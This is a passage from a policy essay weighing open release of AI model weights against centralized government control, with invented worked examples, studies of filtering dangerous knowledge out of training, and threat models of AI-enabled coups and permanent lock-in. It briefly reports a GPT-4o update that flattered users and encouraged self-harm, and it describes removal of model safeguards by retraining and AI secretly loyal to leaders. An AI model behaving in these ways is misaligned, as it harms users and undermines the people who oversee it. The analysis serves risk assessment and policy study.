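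Tiers also need cooperation from rival developers. In 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, an open model, for extra tests. It trained the model to do harmful tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had found a serious danger and held its model back, people would soon have had a substitute anyway.

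Tiered release lets developers keep the option of full publication and gives approved researchers some access in the meantime. Developers have to pay for screening, monitoring and computing infrastructure, and everyone without approval has to wait, possibly forever. Özcan and colleagues accept that future models may be too capable for any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. If that happened to every frontier model, a policy meant to avoid both extremes would leave the best AI with a few companies. Özcan and colleagues hope that better safeguards, such as models that resist retraining or have had dangerous knowledge removed, will allow more releases, but they describe these methods as early-stage.

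### Who inherits the preparations

Preparation is cheap compared with what AI companies earn. Roll Call (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 and a House committee voted unanimously to authorize $20 million a year from 2027. The UK's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act is less than Anthropic was earning in a day by August 2026.

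Preparing for both costs money, and it also creates a risk of abuse, because a later government will inherit whatever this one builds. Winter and Bullock respond to critics who say that regulators with new tools will look for excuses to use them. They argue that testing staff, reporting duties and whistleblower protection are not coercive powers, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, but they concede that they can't rule out abuse.

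They concede more to critics who fear that a government could use AI to entrench itself, so they left broader emergency powers off their list, although a real emergency might require those powers. They also suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They argue that many measures improve a government's ability to protect its citizens more than its ability to threaten them.

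The reply about supervision is weakest when the danger comes from the White House, which Winter and Bullock partly rely on to supervise the agencies. Congress has also lost a way to protect a regulator from the president. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in June that the president can fire, at will, members of agencies long considered independent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The proposed law on illegal orders is weak for a different reason, which is that a government that holds a model's weights can train the model not to refuse, as any user of an open model can.

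President Biden's administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and MeriTalk notes that it survived the change of president with a new name and mission. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A letter from the office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) urged officials to let the research be published. CAISI kept testing models and informing the government, but the public learned less about what the tests found.

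This is a poor outcome, but it doesn't show that the testing office made the government more dangerous. The administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of its kind. A government without AI experts can still apply an old law more broadly, so refusing to build expertise would have given little protection.

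Bullock takes the June order as evidence for preparation, because a surprised government had to improvise with powers not designed for AI. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports him in part. The government acted three days after the launch, based on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but a good testing office could have checked it within days.

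However, the United States already had such an office, CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order and that its results had little influence on the decision. Officials had expertise available, but no law required them to use it. More money for testing would not have fixed this, but a legal procedure might have, such as a requirement that the government publish a technical finding before restricting a model.

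The invented example shows roughly how much added danger would cancel the benefits of preparation. Suppose society has a 50 percent chance of learning in time whether its defences hold without preparation, and an 80 percent chance with it. If society doesn't learn, the developer releases the weights anyway after waiting. With a lock-in probability of 0.10, holding the weights back is worth 2.24 without preparation and 3.54 with it. That gain disappears if preparation itself raises the lock-in probability to about 0.19, even if it costs no money.

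Winter and Bullock warn governments against counterproductive measures, but their calculation about a 5 percent chance of success includes only two outcomes, a benefit and wasted money. If a measure also has a 1 percent chance of doing five times as much harm as the good it might do, its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting its cost.

Some of their measures carry much less of this danger than others. Whistleblower protection, published safety plans and independent auditors give information to people outside the government, who can use it against officials as well as companies. Confidential reports give it only to the government. Better security for weights keeps out foreign spies, but it also leaves fewer copies that a government would have to seize.

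Flexible definitions need particular care. thezvi describes an August 2026 dispute over a bill that, according to one early analysis, would not end open models but would let a regulator change the thresholds. An agency needs that freedom to keep up with the technology, but a later agency could use it to bring almost every open model under its control. Congress could limit this danger by letting the agency adjust thresholds within a fixed range and having larger changes expire unless Congress approves them.

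## How far can each choice be undone?

Nobody can recall published weights or easily dislodge an entrenched monopoly. But the harm from released weights can end while copies remain, and a government can control a country's frontier AI for years and still give it up. Asking the same questions about each choice makes them easier to compare: whether anyone can reverse the act, whether anyone can contain its effects, whether those effects fade with time, and who would have to agree to a reversal.

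### Permanent files, temporary harm

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Open models are also harder to repair, since a host can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it.

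The value of being able to recall a model depends on how long the harm would continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model does 4 units of harm in its first year, and that the harm falls by a third each year after that. The total is 12, the same as the loss in the worked example. A host that withdrew the model after a year would limit the harm to 4, so recall is worth 8. If the harm fell by only a tenth each year, the total would be 40 and recall would be worth 36. But if all the harm came from one attack in the first month, recall would be worth nothing, and the host's only advantage would be the chance to notice and block the attacker beforehand.

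Some harm from releasing a model's weights probably fades. An attacker with a 2026 model can look for security holes in 2026 software, but by 2029 its makers should have closed many of them with the help of better models. The attacker will still have a working copy of the model, but it should find fewer holes, except where nobody has installed the updates.

Other kinds of harm require only a fixed level of ability, so a model that can help cause them doesn't become safe just because a better one overtakes it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Newer image models don't make the old ones less useful for this. Likewise, a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus would be just as helpful ten years later, unless vaccines or the screening of DNA orders had improved.

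Nobody can confidently say how fast people abandon old weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, researchers have trouble tracking where open models spread and how people use them. Some harm can be repaired quickly, as when a company replaces stolen passwords, but other harm, such as deaths in an epidemic, is permanent however briefly anyone uses the model.

Hardware and skill limit who can misuse a large model, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The hardware limit will weaken as chips improve, because a model as large as Kimi K3 will run on cheaper machines. An old open model therefore becomes easier to run while defenders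 get better at resisting it.

Recalling a model would require the agreement of everyone who has a copy, including people nobody can identify. Reducing the harm is easier because it doesn't require their agreement. A browser maker can patch its software, a DNA supplier can screen its orders, and a cloud company can refuse to run a dangerous model. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer discovers an unacceptable danger after release, the only options left are responses like these from the wider ecosystem.

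### Removing the dangerous knowledge before release

The permanence of a file matters less if it never contained the dangerous knowledge. Developers usually train a model on nearly everything they can collect and then teach it to refuse some requests. Researchers have also tried to make finished models forget what they know, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. (A step is one small update to the weights.)

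In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge related to biological threats out of models from the start by filtering the training text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. A list of suspect terms flagged about 8 percent of the documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, while a milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

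O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

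The researchers concede that 10,000 training steps is not many for an attacker with the right equipment. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, since the harmless test material alone cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost would stop most individuals, but a state or a rich terrorist group could afford it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that somebody gave them, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

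Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and poorly for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. Whether it can work for hacking remains an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

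In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. Their models were too small to show real ability with weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both filters worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models of concern are much larger than these.

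Filtering also removes knowledge that some people need, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second model for them, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a cheaper method, which AE Studio, a technology company, developed with Anthropic. For each dangerous subject, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules learn from all of them, while the rest of the network learns from only some. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in those modules, which the developer can keep for approved users and delete from the published weights.

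The researchers tested the method on models with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data had, and the method took a fifth as much training as five separate filtered models. It was also less sensitive to missing labels. When the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject, the model with its modules deleted had as much knowledge of the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model has after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the difference between keeping a module and deleting it grew with model size.

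Roland and colleagues tested only a weak attacker, however. They retrained the models on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is a good but incomplete guide to what a model can do. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its July statement, Anthropic named modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

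The largest model in these three studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about four hundred times that size. A very capable model might also work out what its developer left out. Casper and colleagues treat this as unsettled, since researchers can't yet predict which abilities a model will develop from which data. A developer also has to decide what is dangerous before training, because it can't remove a module from copies that people already have. These methods still offer the best prospect of publishing a strong model without its most dangerous ability in biology, but there is much less reason for optimism about hacking.

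### How control could become permanent

At first, centralizing control is easier to undo than releasing weights, because a new national AI agency's staff and machines could still go back to the organizations they came from. It would become harder to undo if the agency grew strong enough to prevent this.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), a note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, is the most careful discussion of the choice. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should have one project or several to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Several of their points bear on whether a single project could later be broken up.

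A single project has no rival developers with the skill to recognise wrongdoing in its systems and a motive to expose it. Few outsiders can then tell, for example, whether its leaders have trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them.

Competition also makes companies sell their best systems, because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best models for itself and give the public weaker ones. It would then have better advice, software and cyber defences than anyone trying to limit its power. It would probably also work closely with the government, so a president who ought to supervise the project might come to depend on it.

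A well-designed project could have safeguards against this. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, or face legal limits on making money and lobbying politicians. But Hadshar and Davidson note that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project or its government could abandon them.

Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single project is tentative. One project would reduce the pressure on Western developers to neglect safety in order to win a race, although regulation could do some of that. The United States might increase its lead over China by pooling its chips, and so gain time to be careful, but China might respond by pooling its own. A single project would have fewer systems to guard against theft and more money to guard them, but it would attract more serious attacks. They conclude that it is "very unclear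 whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, and they advise anyone very confident that it would be good to be less confident.

Advanced AI could also let rulers do without other people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems that obey only the leader could do those jobs, a refusal by human staff would no longer stop a coup or end an established regime.

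*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how such a regime might last indefinitely. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over the police and military, and store copies of its weights in several places. The government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose. Because weights are easy to copy, the regime would be hard to remove, just as an openly released model is hard to recall now.

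A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As an invented example, a regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in each decade has about a 4 percent chance of surviving 310 years. If it faces that 10 percent risk only once in each of MacAskill's lengthening periods, the first five of which total 310 years, its chance rises to 59 percent. If the risk also halves with every period, its chance of never falling is about 81 percent.

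The argument depends on leaders becoming steadily more secure in power, which MacAskill makes plausible but can't demonstrate. He assumes that AGI is likely within our lifetimes and will probably cause explosive technological progress. That progress would also destabilize whoever was in power, and he expects stability only later, when there is less left to invent. He isn't confident that any particular route to lasting control will come about. Overall, he estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. The estimate covers human extinction and AI takeover as well as entrenched human rule, so it can't be used as the lock-in probability in the worked example.

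How far centralized control can be undone also depends on who holds it. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a project that gained a decisive lead might return power to others, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. A company is the least likely to gain such a lead, since its government has far more force and can monitor it and intervene. Nobody inside the country can do the same to a government project, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. If those countries were partners in the project, they could oppose a member that became authoritarian, but fewer strong countries would be left outside to resist the project as a whole.

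The note recommends that any such project begin under a temporary agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after some years. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which its members founded in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a dominant position. In 1973 they replaced these with permanent agreements that gave the United States less control. This worked while the other members could still bargain, but a project with an overwhelming lead could refuse to negotiate when the date came.

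### Monopolies, wartime controls and dictatorships that ended

Concentrated power has ended many times before. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and split it up ten years later. In both cases, the company had no means of resisting a court's orders by force. The same should be true of an AI company as long as the government doesn't depend on it. The main difference is that an AI company could change beyond recognition in ten years, so a lawsuit as long as AT&T's might be too slow.

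Governments have also given up emergency powers. The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. Britain kept food rationing until 1954, nine years after the Second World War ended. These controls had a clear purpose that ended with the war or with the shortages that followed it. Voters also disliked them and could say so at elections. An agency created to prevent AI-assisted attacks would have no such end point, because the danger would remain as long as the technology did.

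Nuclear energy is closer to the AI case. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear technology, citing the danger of the bomb. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors but kept weapons under government control. A government can therefore give up some control over a dangerous technology while keeping control of the most dangerous part. America's monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949 because the Soviet Union built one. A foreign AI project could end a monopoly in the same way, but citizens at home would gain little if both governments kept their best systems to themselves.

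AI could have its largest effect on how dictatorships fall. In 1974 Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted nearly half a century. In October 1989 East German security forces let a huge demonstration in Leipzig go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after units refused to storm the Russian parliament. Each time, people the rulers needed turned against them or stood aside. If machines had been doing those people's jobs, the outcome might have been different.

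Rulers still need people to carry out their orders. An index by Anthropic finds that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with workers on only 0.3 percent of them. A dictator might pay far more for robots than an employer would, so the 0.3 percent figure is only somewhat reassuring. AI could also replace censors and informers long before it replaced soldiers, because censoring and informing are mostly reading and listening. If this helped a regime find its opponents early enough, it might rarely need to order soldiers to shoot them.

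Death and succession have ended other regimes. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975. MacAskill points out that leaders who lived indefinitely, or who left behind AI copies of themselves, would remove this source of change. Such technology is much more speculative than automated surveillance, but a regime can survive its leader's death without it, as in North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948.

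We can't tell from these examples how often entrenched power ends, because they are only a selection. MacAskill's historical cases, such as the medieval crusade that destroyed the Cathars, a Christian sect, show that rulers often try to eliminate opposition and sometimes succeed. The cases of reversal show that many fail. Even a complete count would leave out how much each reversal took. Nazi Germany lasted only twelve years, but removing it took a world war. Entrenchment, as defined here, depends on how much it takes to reverse control, so Nazi control was entrenched even though it ended.

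The record of earlier monopolies is a better guide to the early years of centralized control than to a world with AGI. As long as soldiers are human, courts are independent and other countries have comparable models, an AI monopoly should be about as reversible as earlier ones were. The record becomes less relevant as those conditions disappear, and how quickly that would happen is the largest uncertainty in the comparison.

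This also affects how to estimate the lock-in probability, h, which is the chance that a government takes over frontier AI during the wait and that the takeover is entrenched by the time the wait ends. If, say, there is a 30 percent chance of a takeover and a 40 percent chance that it would be entrenched by then, h is 12 percent. Using the 30 percent figure as h exaggerates the case for early release. Assuming that governments always give back emergency powers understates that case, because it treats the chance of entrenchment as zero.

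The table separates the act from its effects and shows how far the evidence supports each judgement.

| | Published weights | Confidence | Centralized control | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the act? | No, because the copies remain | High | Yes at first, through ordinary law; possibly not once the holder can resist | High for the first years; low on when they end |
| Can anyone contain the effects? | Partly, since large models need costly hardware and filtering may keep out some biology | Moderate for hardware; low for filtering at frontier scale | Partly, while courts, rival developers and other countries remain independent | Moderate today; low after AGI |
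| Do the effects fade? | Probably for much hacking; little for help with pathogens or abusive images, unless defences improve | Moderate on the difference; low on the speed | Often in the past, through deaths, defections and rivals; AI could weaken all three | Moderate for the past; low for the future |
| Who would have to agree? | Everyone with a copy, to recall it; only defenders, to reduce the harm | High | The holder, or people strong enough to force it | High |
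| Degree of irreversibility | Almost complete for the files; anywhere from slight to complete for the harm | High for the files; moderate for the harm | Low at the start; close to complete in the worst case | Moderate at the start; low for the worst case |

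## What does waiting teach, and does the choice survive the wait?

Because both choices can be hard to undo, it seems sensible to learn more before making either. In the worked example, holding the weights while learning more was worth 6, compared with 2.2 for releasing them now. The figure of 6 depends on the news always being right and arriving while the developer can still act on it. If either assumption fails badly enough, releasing early is better.

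### How accurate the news has to be

Suppose the developer gets a signal, such as a test result, that is right with probability q whether the defences hold or fail. It publishes the weights if the signal is favourable and keeps them otherwise. With probability 0.6 the defences hold, and the developer then publishes with probability q, for a gain of 10. With probability 0.4 they fail, and it then publishes by mistake with probability 1 − q, for a loss of 12. Holding is therefore worth

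0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 12(1 − q) = 10.8q − 4.8.

This is more than 2.2 when q is above 7/10.8, or about 0.65. Like the rest of the example, these figures are invented.

A standard of 0.65 is not very demanding, since a coin toss is right half the time. If q is below about 0.56, the signal is worthless even if it is better than a coin toss, because the odds favour release even after bad news and the developer would release whatever it heard. Between 0.56 and 0.65, the signal improves the later decision, but by less than the first-period gain of 1 that the developer gives up by waiting.

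Real tests rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when the defences work, and m the chance of wrongly passing the model when they fail. Holding the weights is then worth 6(1 − f) − 4.8m, which is better than releasing now if 6f + 4.8m is below 3.8. With these payoffs, raising f lowers the value of holding slightly more than raising m by the same amount. If the loss from failed defences were 60 instead of 12, raising m would lower that value four times as much as raising f, so the best test for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic is one that produces few wrong passes, even if it raises many false alarms.

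### What a test before release can show

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, shows how much a developer can find out before releasing a model's weights. Because users can train out a model's refusals, the researchers retrained gpt-oss as a skilled attacker would, making it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises that require breaking into a prepared system.

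The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI got this good evidence about the model's abilities without publishing anything.

Test results are weaker evidence about what the weights will allow in later years, because attackers will have better methods and more computing power than the testers had. The Decoder reports a study in which researchers gave the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per hacking task instead of two million. The length of the tasks it could handle, measured by the time a human would need, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A developer who had stopped testing at two million tokens would have badly underestimated the model.

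A test of the model also can't show whether society's defences will work. Suppose that only models with a certain dangerous ability can do harm, and that a test detects it perfectly. If half of all models have the ability and the defences fail against 80 percent of those, the chance of failure is 0.4, as before. A developer that publishes only if its model lacks the ability can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is nearly as good as full learning. But if 80 percent of models have the ability and the defences fail against half of those, the chance of failure is again 0.4, and waiting for the test is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is less than releasing at once, so even a perfect test of the model is not worth waiting for if most of the uncertainty is about the defences.

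### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The question of whether anyone can learn about the defences without releasing the model resembles a dispute among economists about how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

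In their numerical example, the chance that such a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth justifies more caution in this example because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit.

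These delays are long partly because society learns little from a year without a disaster. By their formula, one such year lowers the estimated chance from 20 percent to 19.2 percent, and twenty lower it to about 8 percent. The result also assumes that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they note that society might also learn from early adoption, in which case some experimentation could be worthwhile.

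Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing without adoption. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3 per period, with no discounting. A planner who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below one third. If the planner can learn from use and reverse the adoption afterwards, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of one half, because any harm is discovered in the first period and can be avoided in the second.

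If adoption is irreversible, as publishing weights is, learning by use moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. With the same payoffs, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent would adopt everywhere if nothing could be learned, but should adopt in about 58 percent of the economy with learning by use. A planner who puts it at 35 percent would adopt nowhere without learning, but should adopt in about 46 percent of the economy with it. The kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which Gans calls "lab learning", never gives a reason to speed up irreversible adoption, and it gives optimists a reason to delay.

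Gans thinks laboratory tests can reveal a technology's direct effects but not the effects that arise once many people respond to it. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. The same is probably true of society's defences against an open model.

But a developer can learn a good deal about how people use its model without publishing the weights. It can give customers hosted access and withdraw the model if things go badly, and it can study what people do with weaker models that others have already published. Publishing its own weights adds information mainly about users who avoid hosted models or strip out safeguards, and about harms that weaker open models can't yet cause. That information is valuable, but society can't get it without taking the risk being studied.

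*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns more than the regulator does, both from scaling up and as time passes. For a regulator who wants a guarantee against the worst case, the best rule is a cap that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how far it would go itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further but lets it go more slowly. This is also the only such rule that the regulator will have no reason to abandon later.

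The proof assumes that the firm is too eager. Its payoff rises and falls with society's, but it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. If such a firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it must have learned something worrying, and society gains from its restraint. A company that earns money from exclusive access to a closed model is different, because it may hold back weights that it knows to be safe. The proof also assumes there is only one firm, so nobody else can release a similar technology while the regulator is learning. And a cap works best for a technology that grows in small steps, which doesn't describe publishing weights all at once.

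### When better information makes things worse

In all these models, information is harmless in itself because a planner can always ignore it. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, studies cases where people respond to news with an action nobody can undo, such as a bank run or a revolt. More precise information moves their beliefs further in both directions, so it is more likely to push them past the point at which they act. Kirk concludes that such a group may prefer to choose a less precise source of information beforehand.

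A government that might take over frontier AI could be in this position. Suppose it will do so if it thinks the defences have more than a 60 percent chance of failing. It now puts the chance at 40 percent, so without further news it does nothing. Researchers then run a test that is right 90 percent of the time. The test has a 42 percent chance of reporting failure, which would raise the government's estimate to 86 percent and trigger a takeover. In one out of seven such takeovers, the test would be wrong and the defences would have held.

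Whether this is bad depends on what a takeover is worth. In the three-action example, centralized control brought 8 if the defences failed and −9 if they held, so the test still adds 0.36 × 8 − 0.06 × 9 = 2.34. The information does harm only if a takeover would be a disaster in most of the cases where it happens. Kirk's result assumes something like this, because in his model crossing the threshold makes permanent collapse likely. It also depends on where beliefs start, since if a government had already decided on a takeover, news could only dissuade it. If Alexander is right that the first serious harm will bring drastic action, how a government responds to bad results matters as much as the quality of the test.

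### If someone else publishes first

A good test is of little use if another developer publishes a substitute before the results come in. Let s be the probability that this happens during the wait, and suppose the substitute does exactly as much good and harm as the developer's own model would. Society then gets 1.2, the same as if the developer had waited, learned nothing and published. With perfect information otherwise, holding is worth

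(1 − s) × 6 + s × 1.2 = 6 − 4.8s.

With perfect information, holding is better than releasing now only if s is below 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79. That limit is high, but it falls quickly as the information becomes less reliable. If the signal is right with probability q, holding is better only if (1 − s)(10.8q − 6) is above 1.

| How often the signal is right (q) | Holding is better while the chance of a substitute (s) is below |
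|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |

The danger of lock-in reduces the margin further. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time and the chance of a substitute is 30 percent, holding is worth about 3.8 when control stays open. If release would completely prevent lock-in, it then becomes the better choice when the probability of lock-in exceeds about 0.12, compared with 0.24 under perfect information and no substitutes.

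Even if a substitute is certain (s = 1), the developer that waits loses only the first-period gain of 1 in this example. Waiting may also have a benefit that the formula leaves out, because defenders can use the time to prepare. If preparation raises the chance that the defences hold from 60 percent to p, a substitute at the end of the wait is worth 22p − 12, which is more than 2.2 when p is above about 65 percent. An improvement of five percentage points therefore justifies the wait, even if the developer learns nothing and somebody else is certain to publish.

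It is hard to know how much protection a delay will bring. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for a different danger, the loss of human control over AI. In its scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, but can delay the leading laboratory by at most a year without letting a rival overtake it. Safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, including the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

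Gan takes his inputs from a forecasting group's judgments and notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured how productive work on defences against misuse is, either. Giving software makers six months is worthwhile if they use the time to find and fix holes and users install the fixes. But publishing a fix can also help attackers if the update reaches users late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per release.

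### Why rivals don't wait

The chance of a substitute depends partly on whether other developers think waiting pays. Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) extends the theory of investment under uncertainty to several firms that can each expand when they choose. Every expansion lowers the market price, so a firm that waits for better information may find that its rivals have taken the profit. In his simplest version, n identical firms face a demand whose elasticity is γ, meaning that sales rise by γ percent when the price falls by 1 percent. Each firm invests when a new unit of capacity is worth

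nγ/(nγ − 1)

times its cost. If γ is 1.5, a monopolist waits until the investment is worth three times its cost. With two firms the multiple is 1.5, with five it is 1.15, and with ten it is 1.07. Competition removes nearly all of the margin that made waiting valuable.

The firms in Grenadier's model lose profit when a rival moves first, and developers of open models similarly lose users and attention. Competition therefore reduces each firm's private reward for waiting. Society would still benefit from knowing whether the defences hold, but each developer has too much to lose by waiting to find out. This is a familiar reason for regulation, though a rule that binds only some developers leaves the others free to release their weights.

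Recent releases leave little time for careful study. In 2019, OpenAI took nine months to publish the full version of GPT-2. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Chinese developers now typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI offered the model through its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Those twelve days allow time for some laboratory tests but are too short to find out how society would cope.

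The longer American delays don't necessarily produce more information. RedMonk, an analyst firm, says that developers once delayed release mostly for safety reviews and now do so mostly for commercial reasons. While developers sell exclusive access, society misses the early benefits of release and learns more only if someone is also running tests.

Even if every developer cares only about the public good, one of them can end everyone's option to wait by releasing a model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), describes a group in which any member can take an action alone and each judges its value with some error. The action happens if a single member thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment. Suppose a release would be harmful and each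 developer has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If developers judge independently, the chance of release is 16 percent with one developer, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten.

The same thing can happen to developers who all wait and test. If ten developers each have a similar model and a test that is right 90 percent of the time, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one test will wrongly pass a dangerous model. Waiting is then worth about 2.9 to society, compared with 4.9 when only one developer has the model. With fifteen developers, waiting is worth slightly less than releasing at once.

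This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all fifteen relied on one test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that members of such a group share their reasoning and be willing to defer to its collective judgment. Sharing results takes little effort and should help. Deferring is harder to defend when the group consists mostly of companies that profit from keeping models closed, because their common judgment may be biased. If any one of the fifteen bodies could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and some safe models would never come out.

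### How far open models trail closed ones

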